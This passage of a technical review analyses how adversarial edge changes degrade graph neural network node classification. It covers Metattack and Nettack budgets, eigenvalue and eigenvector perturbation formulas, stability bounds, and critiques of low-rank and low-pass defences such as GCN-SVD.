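On Cora, it takes roughly two changed edges to cause one more error at every budget. Changing 253 edges (5%) causes about 138 extra errors among the roughly 1,990 test nodes, and changing 1,267 (25%) causes about 715. On Citeseer, each extra error takes about ten changed edges at 5% and between three and four at 25%. At the largest budget, the GCN's accuracy on Cora falls below the 55.1% that Kipf and Welling's MLP reached without any edges and with fewer training labels.

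More recent measurements agree only in part. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Metattack with a 25% budget lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 45.7% on Cora, from 71.3% to 49.9% on Citeseer and from 86.0% to 56.5% on Pubmed. But *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) reports 74.6% accuracy on Cora at a 20% budget, 15 points above Huang and colleagues' figure. Ma, Wang and Yan kept all 2,708 nodes of Cora and tuned their GCN, and versions of Metattack differ in strength, but it is not clear that any of this explains such a large gap.

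Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments on attacks against single nodes in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, and found that the choice of target nodes and the way the victim model is trained can completely distort comparisons between attacks. An accuracy figure for "Metattack at 20%" is therefore hard to interpret without the rest of the set-up.

### Does a dense graph protect the model?

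Accuracy on Github barely falls. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the graph's density, since a node there has about 45 neighbours and Metattack mostly adds edges, which matter less to a node that already has many.

Density probably isn't the whole explanation, because a percentage budget grows with density. At 25%, the attack makes one change at the average node for every four neighbours it had, on Github as on Cora. Polblogs is also dense, with 27 neighbours per node, yet the same attack cut a GCN's accuracy there from 95.7% to 45.2%. That is worse than always predicting the larger of Polblogs' two classes, which would score at least 50%.

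It seems more likely that some models, including the GCN, predicted the same class for almost every node in Github. Such models hardly use the edges, so changing the edges does little to their accuracy. Github also has two classes, and three different models each have a mean accuracy of exactly 72.97% at some budget, as they would if about 73% of the test nodes belonged to the class they predicted. Two models with more flexible filters reached about 79% on the clean graph, so the data contained useful information that the GCN had missed. The GCN's accuracy also fell little on the heterophilous graph Film, from 27.8% to 25.4%, but it was already close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five classes.

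### What a false neighbour does to an average

On the graphs where accuracy does fall, Metattack mostly adds edges between nodes of different classes. To illustrate the effect of one such edge, suppose every node has a single feature, +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the model takes the plain average over a node and its neighbours. Suppose also that two nodes of the +1 class have neighbours only in that class.

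| | Node with 2 neighbours | Node with 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the clean graph | 1 | 1 |
| Average after one false neighbour | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.50 | (21 − 1)/22 = 0.91 |
| False neighbours needed to reach 0 | 3 | 21 |

The inserted edge also pulls the node at its other end the opposite way, so one change harms two nodes. With a second layer, both pass part of the error to their own neighbours.

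A GCN weights each neighbour by the degrees of both nodes rather than taking a plain average, so a false neighbour has more influence if it has few neighbours itself. Suppose the victim had two neighbours before the attack. A false neighbour that previously had one neighbour gets a weight of 1/√(4 × 3) = 0.29, whereas one that had twenty gets 1/√(4 × 22) = 0.11. An attacker therefore does best to join dissimilar nodes that have few neighbours.

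Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, scored each possible edge by multiplying this weight by a measure of how much a GCN's class predictions for the two nodes differ. They tested the score on evasion attacks against single nodes, allowing only insertions, up to the number of neighbours the target had. Simply inserting the highest-scoring edges misled a GCN on 75% of the targets on Cora, compared with 90% for Nettack, an established attack on single nodes, and 97% for their own best search. So degree and dissimilarity account for much of the harm, but not all.

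The two stronger searches never chose a partner from the target's own class on Cora or Pubmed, and did so at most 1% of the time on Citeseer. On Pubmed, about 89% of the partners came from the class that the model ranked second most likely for the target. On Cora, which has more classes, only about 31% did.

### When deletions matter more

In the example above, deleting a neighbour has no effect, because the remaining values are still +1. Deletions can at most leave a node with only its own features, and if those point to the right class, the prediction stays correct. Insertions have no such limit, and the attacker can choose from far more possible insertions than deletions.

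Deletions become dangerous when a node needs its neighbours to correct its own features. Suppose a node of the +1 class has the misleading value −1, and its two neighbours both have +1. The average over the node and its neighbours is 1/3. Deleting one neighbour lowers this to 0, and so does adding a neighbour with value −1. A second deletion lowers it to −1, but a second insertion lowers it only to −0.2. Deletions can also be the better choice for an attacker if one neighbour supplies most of the evidence, or if the defender removes suspicious edges, because a filter that looks for edges between dissimilar nodes may remove a false edge but cannot restore a missing one.

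### Poisoning also damages the weights

All the damage in an evasion attack comes from the wrong averages, but in a poisoning attack the model also learns from them. In a simple example, a paper's only feature is the share of its words that come from field A, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the averages for one training paper from A and one from B. On the clean graph, these averages are 100% and 0%, so the boundary is at 50%.

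Now the attacker connects the training paper from A to enough papers from B to lower its average to 50%. That paper is still labelled A, so training moves the boundary to 25%. A test paper from B with an average of 30% is then classified as A, even if the attacker changed nothing near it.

This helps explain why nearly all of Metattack's changes on Cora touch one of the 248 training nodes. If that also holds at a 25% budget, about 1,200 changes touch these nodes. That is an average of nearly five per training node, while the average node on Cora has only about four neighbours before the attack.

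Ngo and colleagues compared evasion and poisoning when the attacker changed one edge per target. On Cora, Nettack misled a GCN on 29.6% of the targets when the model stayed fixed (evasion) and 33.5% when it was retrained (poisoning). On Citeseer the figures were 28.1% and 36.4%. For PR-BCD the difference was under one percentage point on both graphs. Part of the increase may not come from poisoning, because the original model classified every target correctly, and a retrained model would probably get a few of them wrong even on the clean graph. A single edge also leaves little room to corrupt the weights, so these results are little guide to what 1,200 changes around the training nodes can do.

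### Random changes of the same size

Randomly inserted edges affect the average over a node's neighbours in the same way, but they land where they do less damage. A 5% budget on Cora gives 253 edges with 506 ends, or about one end for every five nodes, and roughly six in seven of these edges join different classes. If the figure that Geisler and colleagues found for Cora-ML carries over, only about 23% of nodes can be misclassified by a single change, even the worst one for that node. Ignoring any damage to the weights, this suggests that accuracy would fall by no more than about four points. The loss is probably much smaller, because a random partner is seldom the worst one. Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy by seven points at the same budget.

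The advantage of choosing edges carefully is clearer for single targets. Ngo and colleagues included a low-compute attack that picks edges by degree and features, without using gradients. By changing one edge on Cora, it misled the GCN on 13% of targets, compared with 26% to 32% for the gradient-based and other established attacks.

Optimised attacks do not always do much more damage per changed edge than simpler ones, though. Ma and colleagues used DICE with a 40% budget and Metattack with 20%. On Cora, DICE lowered the GCN's accuracy by 12.4 points and Metattack by 6.4, which is about the same damage per edge. On Pubmed the two attacks did equal damage, so Metattack did twice as much per edge, but on a sample of the Products graph it did less per edge than DICE. Zügner and Günnemann had found Metattack far stronger than DICE at equal budgets. The version of Metattack that Ma and colleagues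 ran may have transferred poorly to their models, in which case their results understate the damage a good attacker could do.

### Nodes with few neighbours

*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) lists low-degree nodes among the usual weak points that attacks exploit, and the averages above show why. Under a global attack, however, the difference is small. Fang, Liu and colleagues compared nodes that have at most five neighbours with the full test set, again using Metattack at 25%. The low-degree nodes lost 39.2 points on Cora, against 37.7 for the full test set, and 22.4 on Citeseer, against 21.4. On Pubmed they lost less than the full test set, 27.8 points against 29.5.

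These comparisons understate the gap between nodes with few neighbours and the rest, because most nodes have few neighbours and so dominate the overall figure. If such nodes made up four fifths of Cora's test set, for example, the remaining nodes would have lost about 32 points. Damaged weights also affect nodes of every degree, but a simple calculation for one neighbourhood leaves this out.

The target's degree matters more in attacks on single nodes. Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with many neighbours resist these attacks better. They also found that the usual way of selecting targets includes too few such nodes, which makes attacks look stronger than they are.

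### Better features

Structural attacks don't change the node features, so better features give a model more intact information to use. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing simple features, such as word counts, with features that language models produced from each node's text. The table shows a GCN's accuracy before and after Metattack at 20%, with simple features and with those from E5-Large, a language model with about 300 million parameters. The clean accuracies are calculated from the relative losses that Ma and colleagues report.

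| Graph | Simple features, clean → attacked | E5-Large features, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% → 74.6% | 84.4% → 80.6% |
| Pubmed | 86.2% → 74.1% | 93.1% → 84.7% |
| Products (sample) | 65.9% → 63.8% | 85.0% → 83.2% |
| arXiv papers from 2023 on (sample) | 57.7% → 51.0% | 73.1% → 70.0% |

The better features reduced the loss of accuracy on all four graphs. But much of their lead over simple features under attack was already present on the clean graph, and on Products nearly all of it was. Not every language model helps. On Cora, the GCN's accuracy after the attack was 72.4% with features from ModernBert, below the 74.6% with simple features.

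The language models may have seen the older benchmarks during training, so Ma and colleagues added the recent arXiv papers. They also deliberately included test data when tuning E5-Large. This raised accuracy under attack but hardly changed the relative loss of accuracy, so leaked answers probably don't explain the smaller losses.

A likelier reason is that the new features separate the classes well. On Pubmed, 76% of a paper's nearest neighbours by simple features share its class, compared with 93% by E5-Large features. Architecture also matters. With E5-Large features on Pubmed, accuracy fell only from about 94.1% to 93.9% for GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average. A model that loses so little may hardly need the graph, but finding out whether the edges still help would require comparing it with an MLP trained on the same features. The attackers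 also did not know which model they were attacking, so these results do not cover an attack designed around the new features.

### Are the budgets realistic?

A budget of 25% remains common in tests, and *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it too. That is one changed edge for every four existing ones, which would be hard to miss in most real networks. Some of the changes may also be impossible to make. For example, an attacker can't delete a citation from a paper that someone else has already published.

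Even smaller budgets allow many changes per node if the attacker can concentrate them on a few nodes. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists 2,810 nodes for the Cora-ML graph. Replacing all the neighbours of an average node takes about 12 changes, so a 5% budget of 399 changes could do this to 33 nodes. If the attacker only adds as many false neighbours as each victim has real ones, and joins the victims to each other, the same budget is enough for about 133 nodes.

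Whether a node still belongs to its old class after an attack changes its edges depends on what the class means. A paper about neural networks is still about neural networks if somebody falsifies its citations, because its subject depends on its text. A model that changes its prediction for that paper has made a mistake that it could have avoided by using the node's features. But if the class is a community in a social network, a person whose contacts have all changed may really have moved to another community.

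Polblogs lies in between. Tampering with a blog's links does not change its politics, but the dataset has no node features, so the links are the model's only evidence. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect missing information that no classifier could recover. Limiting the changes at each node, as LR-BCD does, makes it more likely that the original label is still correct and can still be inferred.

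## What edge changes do to the spectrum

Defences based on graph filters assume that attacks disturb some frequencies more than others. If an attack mostly disturbed high frequencies, a low-pass filter would discard most of the damage. Chang and colleagues argue that the safest components are low frequencies inside a certain interval, while Huang and colleagues argue that they are in the middle of the spectrum. Both groups start from a formula for how far changing a single edge moves an eigenvalue.

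### How far one edge moves an eigenvalue

From here on, λ is an eigenvalue of the normalised adjacency Â, not of the Laplacian. Low frequencies therefore have λ near 1, middle frequencies near 0 and high frequencies near −1.

Let v be an eigenvector of Â with length 1, and divide each entry by the square root of the node's degree, so that wᵢ = vᵢ/√dᵢ. With D for the diagonal matrix of degrees, the equation Âv = λv becomes Aw = λDw, and w is called a generalised eigenvector. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives

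$$\lambda = \frac{w^{\top} A\, w}{w^{\top} D\, w}$$

At an eigenvector this ratio is stationary, which means that a small change in w does not alter it to first order. To estimate the effect of a new edge we can therefore keep w fixed and change only the matrices. Adding the edge (i, j) adds 2wᵢwⱼ to the numerator and wᵢ² + wⱼ² to the denominator, which was 1 before. Hence

$$\Delta\lambda \approx 2w_i w_j - \lambda\,(w_i^2 + w_j^2) = \frac{2 v_i v_j}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}} - \lambda\left(\frac{v_i^2}{d_i} + \frac{v_j^2}{d_j}\right)$$

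Deleting an edge has the same effect with the opposite sign. An edge between nodes with few neighbours generally changes the spectrum more, because the effect depends on the nodes' degrees.

The formula in Chang and colleagues' lemma, which Huang and colleagues reuse, is correct only for w but is printed with v, so the degrees are missing. The proof in Chang and colleagues' appendix switches to the generalised problem but treats the eigenvectors of Â as if they solved that problem too.

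The largest eigenvalue provides a quick check of the two formulas. On a connected graph it is always 1, whatever edges an attacker adds, and its w has the same value at every node. The formula with degrees correctly gives a change of 0. The printed formula gives −(√dᵢ − √dⱼ)²/2m on a graph with m edges, which is wrong whenever the two degrees differ.

Two ways of rearranging the correct formula show which edges matter:

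$$\Delta\lambda \approx (1-\lambda)(w_i^2+w_j^2) - (w_i-w_j)^2 = (w_i+w_j)^2 - (1+\lambda)(w_i^2+w_j^2)$$

For a low frequency, 1 − λ is small, so the eigenvalue falls most when the new edge joins nodes with opposite values. For a high frequency, 1 + λ is small, so the eigenvalue rises most when the edge joins nodes with similar values. On a homophilous graph, some of the low-frequency eigenvectors roughly follow the classes, so adding an edge between classes tends to lower their eigenvalues. Most of Metattack's changes are edges of this kind.

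### Joining the two triangles

Suppose we add an edge between nodes 3 and 4 in the earlier graph of two triangles, where nodes 1, 2 and 3 are in one class and nodes 4, 5 and 6 are in the other.

| Component | λ before | First-order estimate | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign at all nodes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One triangle against the other (the classes) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.795 |
| Nodes 3 and 4 against the other four | −0.5 | 0 | −0.167 |
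| Nodes 3, 5 and 6 against nodes 1, 2 and 4 | −0.5 | −0.667 | −0.629 |
| Node 1 against node 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Node 5 against node 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

For the component that separates the classes, every entry of v is 1/√6 or −1/√6 and every degree is 2. The estimated change is 2 × (−1/6)/2 − (1/12 + 1/12) = −1/3. Without the degrees, the formula would give −2/3 and an eigenvalue of 0.333. When eigenvalues repeat, as they do here, the estimate works only for eigenvectors that the new edge does not mix with each other. We can find these eigenvectors from the graph's symmetry.

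The estimate is too low because one edge is a large change to such a small graph. If we keep the old w but divide by the new denominator, the eigenvalue is 5/7, or 0.714. The rest of the difference comes from the change in the eigenvector. Its new entries are proportional to (1, 1, 0.72, −0.72, −1, −1), so the entries for nodes 3 and 4 have moved closer together.

The eigenvalue of one high-frequency component changes more than that of the class component, by 0.333 compared with 0.205, but this change helps the classifier. The high-frequency component is noise, and each averaging step now multiplies it by −1/6 instead of −1/2. The class component used to pass through each step unchanged, but now loses about a fifth of its strength, so 63% is left after two steps and 10% after ten. The size of an eigenvalue's change is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know what the component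 contains.

The frequencies that move also depend on which edge is changed. Deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 from the original graph leaves the class eigenvalue at 1 and moves two high-frequency eigenvalues by 0.5 each. An experiment with mostly changes like this would suggest that low frequencies are safe.

When the attack budget is a percentage of the edges, the fall in the class eigenvalue does not shrink as graphs grow. Suppose a graph has two classes of equal size, every node has the same number of neighbours, and all edges lie within a class. If the attacker adds evenly spread edges between the classes, equal in number to a share ε of the existing edges, the class eigenvalue becomes (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), which is 0.90 for a 5% budget and 0.60 for a 25% budget.

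### The robust interval

Chang and colleagues compare a high-frequency eigenvalue λₐ with a low-frequency one, λ_b, when an attacker changes one edge. Their first theorem needs the condition

$$(w_{a,i} + w_{a,j})^2 > (w_{b,i} - w_{b,j})^2$$

written here with w so that the degrees are right. It compares the main terms of the two rearranged formulas above. If the condition fails, the low frequency may be the more vulnerable one, and Chang and colleagues use this to criticise GCN-SVD, a defence that keeps only the leading low-rank part of the graph.

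The second theorem drops the condition and gives a range for λ_b instead. With δₐ for the change in λₐ, the low frequency moves less than the high one if

$$\frac{2w_{b,i}w_{b,j} - \delta_a}{w_{b,i}^2 + w_{b,j}^2} \;<\; \lambda_b \;<\; \frac{2w_{b,i}w_{b,j} + \delta_a}{w_{b,i}^2 + w_{b,j}^2}$$

and λ_b also lies between 0 and 1. This is the "robust interval", which their own defence, GCN-LFR, tries to learn during training.

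The theorem is less informative than it seems because its condition is equivalent to its conclusion. If we multiply the two inequalities through by the denominator and subtract 2w_{b,i}w_{b,j}, we get the conclusion that the change in λ_b is smaller in size than δₐ. We therefore need to know how far a frequency moves before we can tell whether it lies in the interval. A filter also can't select the interval in advance as a fixed band of the spectrum, because the interval depends on the edge, both eigenvectors and the high frequency chosen for comparison. In the triangles, the class component moves less than one of the four high frequencies and more than the other three.

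The proof also requires δₐ to be positive. To guarantee this, Chang and colleagues assume that Â has a full orthonormal basis of eigenvectors with no negative entries, an assumption they take from Oono and Suzuki. But no graph with an edge has such a basis. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no node has a non-zero entry in both. With n such vectors and n nodes, each vector has exactly one non-zero entry, so the vectors form the standard basis. A matrix with these eigenvectors is diagonal, and since Â has only zeros on its diagonal, it would have to be zero everywhere.

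Replacing δₐ with its absolute value makes the statement about the interval true on any graph, to first order, though it is still only a restatement. The warning that not all low frequencies are robust is correct and follows directly from the formula for one edge.

Chang and colleagues' numerical check supports the same conclusion. They took the lowest quarter of the frequencies on five graphs and changed one edge at each of 40 target nodes. On average, only about 40% of these low frequencies fell inside the interval.

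The extension to non-targeted attacks adds up the changes from single edges. It covers attacks that only insert or only delete edges, and leaves mixed attacks such as Metattack to future work.

### Do middle frequencies move least?

Huang and colleagues plotted the eigenvalues of Cora and Citeseer before and after Metattack and found that those in the middle of the spectrum changed least. For any cut-off p between 0 and 1, they call eigenvalues of at least p low-frequency, those of at most −p high-frequency, and the rest middle. They offer a proof that the expected change of a middle eigenvalue is always smaller in size than that of a low- or high-frequency one.

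The expectation in the proof is a mean over existing edges, so it describes deleting a random edge, whereas Metattack mostly inserts edges. With the correct formula, the mean is zero for every eigenvalue because the formula's two terms cancel when summed over all edges. The 2wᵢwⱼ term sums to wᵀAw, which equals λ, and the λ(wᵢ² + wⱼ²) term sums to λwᵀDw, which also equals λ.

The missing degrees are not the only problem, because the mean is still zero when all nodes have the same degree and the printed formula differs from the correct one only by a constant factor. "Always" cannot be right for insertions either, because the largest eigenvalue stays at 1 and no other eigenvalue can move less than it does.

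The mean of signed changes is weak evidence that an eigenvalue is stable, because increases and decreases can cancel out. If an eigenvalue rises by 0.3 for half of the possible edges and falls by 0.3 for the other half, its mean change is zero even though it is not stable.

A narrower version of the claim does hold. Suppose that all n nodes have d neighbours and that the attacker inserts one edge at random. For any eigenvector whose entries sum to zero, averaging the one-edge formula over all the possible insertions gives

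$$\text{mean of } \Delta\lambda \approx -\frac{2\,\big(1+(n-1)\lambda\big)}{d\,n\,(n-1-d)}$$

On a large graph, the average change in an eigenvalue λ under random edge insertion is nearly proportional to −λ, so both ends of the spectrum move towards the middle and eigenvalues near 0 move least. This fits the plots for Cora and Citeseer, but an attacker who chooses edges carefully can cause changes that differ from this average.

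The plots may also look stable because of repeated zero eigenvalues. If two papers each have a single citation link, to the same third paper, the vector with 1 at one of them, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. A graph with many such pairs therefore has many eigenvalues of exactly 0. The middle of the sorted list can then stay flat even if the attack changes which nodes produce these zeros.

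Huang and colleagues also measured the average distance between the representations of connected nodes, which is closer to a model's output. On Cora, Metattack with a 25% budget changed this distance by 5.4% for a GCN and 2.7% for their mid-pass model, Mid-GCN. The figures were 3.9% and 2.4% on Citeseer, and 6.5% and 4.2% on Github. They counted only nodes with more than ten neighbours, which are rare on Cora. The measure also doesn't track accuracy very well, since the GCN's distances changed most on Github, where its accuracy hardly fell.

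### Eigenvectors turn as well

The *Appendix* estimates how much an attack changes the graph's matrix by replacing the eigenvalues and keeping the old eigenvectors. This leaves out much of what an attacker can do. In the earlier example, rewiring the two triangles changed only the eigenvectors.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when an attack concentrates on one node. Suppose a hypothetical graph has two classes and 5,069 edges, as many as Cora, with nearly all edges inside a class. An attacker connects a node that has four real neighbours, all from its own class, to five nodes from the other class. By the formula for one edge, each insertion lowers the eigenvalue of the class component by about 4/(2 × 5,069), or 0.0004, so all five lower it by only about 0.002. But the eigenvector's value at the attacked node is now roughly the average of its values at these nine neighbours, so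 its sign flips and the component now puts the node in the wrong class.

Lin and colleagues use a standard formula for how eigenvectors respond to a change in the matrix. In terms of Â, it says that the new version of eigenvector k contains a small amount of every other eigenvector l, namely

$$\frac{v_l^{\top}\,(\hat{A}' - \hat{A})\,v_k}{\lambda_k - \lambda_l}$$

The formula works only if the eigenvalues are distinct, so Lin and colleagues add a little random noise to the graph. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the denominator is tiny and the eigenvectors mix strongly. Such small gaps are common on large graphs. Cora has 2,485 eigenvalues in a range of length 2, so the average gap is less than 0.001.

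Suppose that one component has the eigenvalue 0.50 and carries the classes, and another has 0.49 and is noise. An edge change only couples the two, with a numerator of 0.02 in the formula above. The gap is too small for the first-order formula, but with two components we can solve the problem exactly. The new eigenvalues are 0.516 and 0.474, so neither has moved by more than 0.016, but the eigenvectors have turned by 38 degrees.

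The effect on the output depends on the filter. Before the change, a filter that keeps components with eigenvalues above 0.495 and removes the rest returned the whole class signal. It now returns 62% of that signal, plus a noise component about half as large as the original signal. The output of a filter that multiplies by Â changes by only 0.02 for a signal of length 1. Sharp cut-offs like the one in GCN-SVD are therefore risky wherever eigenvalues lie close together.

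### Bounds on the change in the output

For filters without sharp cut-offs, we can bound the change in the output without following individual eigenvalues or eigenvectors. Write ‖M‖ for the spectral norm of a matrix M, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. It is 1 for both Â and Â′. The difference between Âᵏ and Â′ᵏ is a sum of k terms, each of which contains Â − Â′ once. If g is a polynomial with coefficients c₀, c₁ and so on up to c_K, then

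$$\lVert g(\hat{A}) - g(\hat{A}') \rVert \;\le\; \left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,|c_k|\right) \lVert \hat{A} - \hat{A}' \rVert$$

The three simple filters from Huang and colleagues' paper are I + Â (low-pass), I − Â (high-pass) and I − Â² (mid-pass). An attack changes the outputs of the low-pass and high-pass filters by the same amount, with opposite signs, so neither is more stable in absolute terms. On a homophilous graph, the low-pass filter's output contains more of the class signal, so the same change does less damage relative to that signal. The mid-pass filter has a weaker guarantee because the constant in its bound is 2 rather than 1, although its output may well change less than the bound allows.

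Work on bounds for the worst possible input goes back to Levie and colleagues (2019). Chang and colleagues report that Levie's group also added and removed edges at random, and observed that low-pass filters seemed more stable than high-pass ones. The low-pass filter in the simple pair above cannot be more stable in absolute terms, so any such advantage must come from the shapes of the particular filters or from how the change is measured.

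Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2020) treat two graphs as identical if they differ only in how the nodes are numbered. This makes sense when a model is trained on one network and used on another, but it is less useful against an attacker. The rewired triangles are the original ones with nodes 3 and 4 swapped, so such a measure gives the attack a size of zero, even though the attack causes both nodes to be misclassified.

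Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021) extended the worst-case analysis to a GCN with L layers. For d features, each a signal of length 1, the squared change in the output is at most

$$L^2\, d\, \lVert S - S' \rVert^2 \prod_{l=1}^{L} \lVert W^{(l)} \rVert^2$$

where S and S′ are the GCN's averaging matrices before and after the attack. The training that produces the weights matters too, since large weights can amplify a small change in S. Lin and colleagues summarise which edges make S change a lot according to earlier stability studies. Filters become unstable if the changed edges have low-degree endpoints or crowd around a single node.

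### The average change, and an attack based on it

A worst-case bound covers inputs that may look nothing like real features. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, ask how much the output changes on average when the features come from some distribution. They need only the matrix K, whose entry for nodes i and j is the average product of the two nodes' values. With E = S − S′, the expected squared change for one feature is exactly

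$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert E x \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,(E^{\top}E)_{ij}$$

The example of the two triangles shows how much the features matter. If a GCN's averaging matrix acts on signals with a mean squared length of 1, joining nodes 3 and 4 causes the following changes.

| Features | Expected squared change |
|---|---|
| The same value at every node | 0.003 |
| Independent random values | 0.026 |
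| One value per class, with opposite signs | 0.061 |
| Worst possible signal | 0.119 |

The same edge affects features that follow the classes more than twice as much as it affects random features. A defence that uses only the graph does not account for this difference.

For one filter this result is exact. For a network with L layers, Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound, but the proof contains a mistake. With a single feature, weights of 1 and no nonlinear functions, the bound is (L − 1)‖E‖² times the expected squared length of the signal, plus the expected change for one filter. The two triangles give a counterexample when the class signal has length 1. On the clean graph, two layers return the signal unchanged. After the edges 1–4, 2–5 and 3–6 are added, each layer halves the signal, so two layers leave a quarter of it. The squared change is 0.5625, which is more than the bound of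 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

The error is replacing the squared length of a sum with the sum of the squared lengths, which can be too small when the two parts point in similar directions. Multiplying the bound by L corrects this. The corrected bound still never exceeds the worst-case bound, but the improvement is smaller than the paper suggests.

Zhang and colleagues also work out which combinations of edge changes alter the output most. For a filter that adds up the neighbours' values, two insertions at the same node reinforce each other if the new neighbours' features are positively correlated, while an insertion and a deletion at the same node reinforce each other if the two neighbours' features are negatively correlated. Zhang and colleagues argue that this justifies DICE's rule of deleting edges within classes and inserting edges between them.

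This justification is only partly convincing, because the formula for this filter does not depend on how the node itself relates to its neighbours. Replacing a false neighbour with a real one scores as highly as the reverse, even though the first change would repair the graph. The justification works better for a filter based on the unnormalised Laplacian D − A, where each edge's own contribution is proportional to the expected squared difference between its endpoints, so edges between classes score higher.

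*Stability Analysis of Signed Graphs under Structural Perturbations* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the formula to graphs whose edges can be positive or negative, such as friendships and hostilities. For a filter that adds up neighbours' values using these signs, flipping an edge's sign contributes four times as much on its own as inserting or deleting the edge. In Zhang and Zhang's tests, changes chosen with the extended formula did the most damage to link prediction, but the paper does not test node classification.

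Zhang and colleagues use their result to build an attack called Prob-PGD. It estimates K from the node features, then uses projected gradient descent, as in Xu and colleagues' attack, to find the edge changes with the largest expected effect on the filter's output. The attacker needs the graph, the features and the type of filter, but no labels or trained weights. Zhang and colleagues tested Prob-PGD as an evasion attack and compared it with random changes and with Wst-PGD, a version that maximises the worst-case change. The attacker could change 1,000 edges on Cora, nearly a fifth of the total, and 5% of the edges on MUTAG and ENZYMES, where the task is to classify whole molecules or proteins. The tests included a simplified version of GIN, a model that adds up neighbours' features without dividing by degree.

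| Data and model | Clean | Random changes | Wst-PGD | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 80.1% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| Cora, GIN | 74.9% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| MUTAG, GCN | 70.0% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 42.9% |
| MUTAG, GIN | 82.9% | 70.5% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| ENZYMES, GCN | 56.3% | 49.6% | 52.6% | 44.3% |

Prob-PGD changed the models' outputs more than either alternative in all nine combinations of data and model, and it lowered accuracy the most in eight of them. For GIN on MUTAG, random changes lowered accuracy more. MUTAG has only 188 graphs, and about 38 were used for testing, so each test graph accounts for more than two and a half percentage points of accuracy.

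On Cora, the attack lowered the GCN's score by only 2.2 points, barely more than random changes did. This is partly because dividing by degrees limits how much any edge change can alter the output. Prob-PGD changed the GCN's output 14% more than random edges did, but it changed GIN's output about 45 times as much.

The other reason is that a large change in the output need not be harmful. Geisler and colleagues' PGD attack, which used the labels and the model's weights, lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML by more than seven times as many points with a 10% budget. The graph and training set were different, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Prob-PGD ignores decision boundaries, so it may use much of its budget on changes that alter no predictions.

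## Low-rank and low-frequency defences

If an attack mainly disturbs the weaker components of a graph, a defender can rebuild the graph from the stronger ones and train on the result. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues proposed this defence, usually called GCN-SVD, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)* (2020). They found that Nettack, an attack on single nodes, mainly changed the small singular values of the adjacency matrix and left the large ones almost unchanged.

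The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a weighted sum of simple matrices:

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ have length 1, the weights σᵢ are the singular values, and the rank of the matrix is the number of weights above zero. GCN-SVD keeps only the first r terms. No other matrix of rank r is closer to the original in total squared difference. Entezari and colleagues truncated the feature matrix in the same way, then trained a GCN on the two truncated matrices. On Citeseer this reduced Nettack's success rate from 98% to 36%.

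Entezari and colleagues choose r based on the size of the attack. Nettack makes d + 2 changes at a target with d neighbours. Taken alone, these changes form a star around the target, with largest singular value √(d + 2). Entezari and colleagues reason that truncation removes the attack if σᵣ is larger than this, so they choose r small enough that few nodes have more than about σᵣ² neighbours. On Citeseer, fewer than 1% of nodes have more than 20 neighbours, so truncating with σᵣ near 4.7 should remove the attack on almost every target.

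The target's real neighbourhood is also a star, with singular value √d. A cut-off high enough to remove d + 2 false edges therefore removes the d real ones too, unless they belong to a larger pattern such as a dense cluster. This helps explain why truncation lowers accuracy on clean graphs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *GARNET* that a truncated GCN's clean accuracy on Cora rose considerably as they kept more components.

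### Truncation is not a low-pass filter

For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Truncation therefore keeps strongly negative eigenvalues, which belong to high frequencies, as well as strongly positive ones. A node with d neighbours that have no other links produces the eigenvalues √d and −√d, so truncation keeps both or neither. GCN-SVD also decomposes the adjacency matrix without first dividing by node degrees, so nodes with many neighbours account for a large share of the top components.

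The two triangles from the earlier example show how truncation can go wrong. After an attacker joins nodes 3 and 4, the adjacency matrix has eigenvalues 2.41, 1.73, −0.41, −1, −1 and −1.73. The table gives the weights of three edges after two kinds of truncation.

| Components kept | Edge 1–2 | Edge 1–3 | False edge 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three largest singular values (2.41, 1.73, −1.73) | 0.55 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
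| Two largest eigenvalues (2.41, 1.73) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

Truncation strengthens the false edge. By the reasoning above, it should have removed the edge, which alone has a singular value of 1, well below the cut-off of 1.73. That reasoning fails because the decomposition of an attacked graph is not the sum of the decompositions of the clean graph and the changes. The false edge contributes to several components, including the one with eigenvalue −1.73.

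Keeping only the largest eigenvalues does better here, though it still leaves some of the false edge. *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022) applies this version to the normalised adjacency matrix. This is a low-pass filter with a sharp cut-off, and it shares the weakness of such filters when two eigenvalues lie close together.

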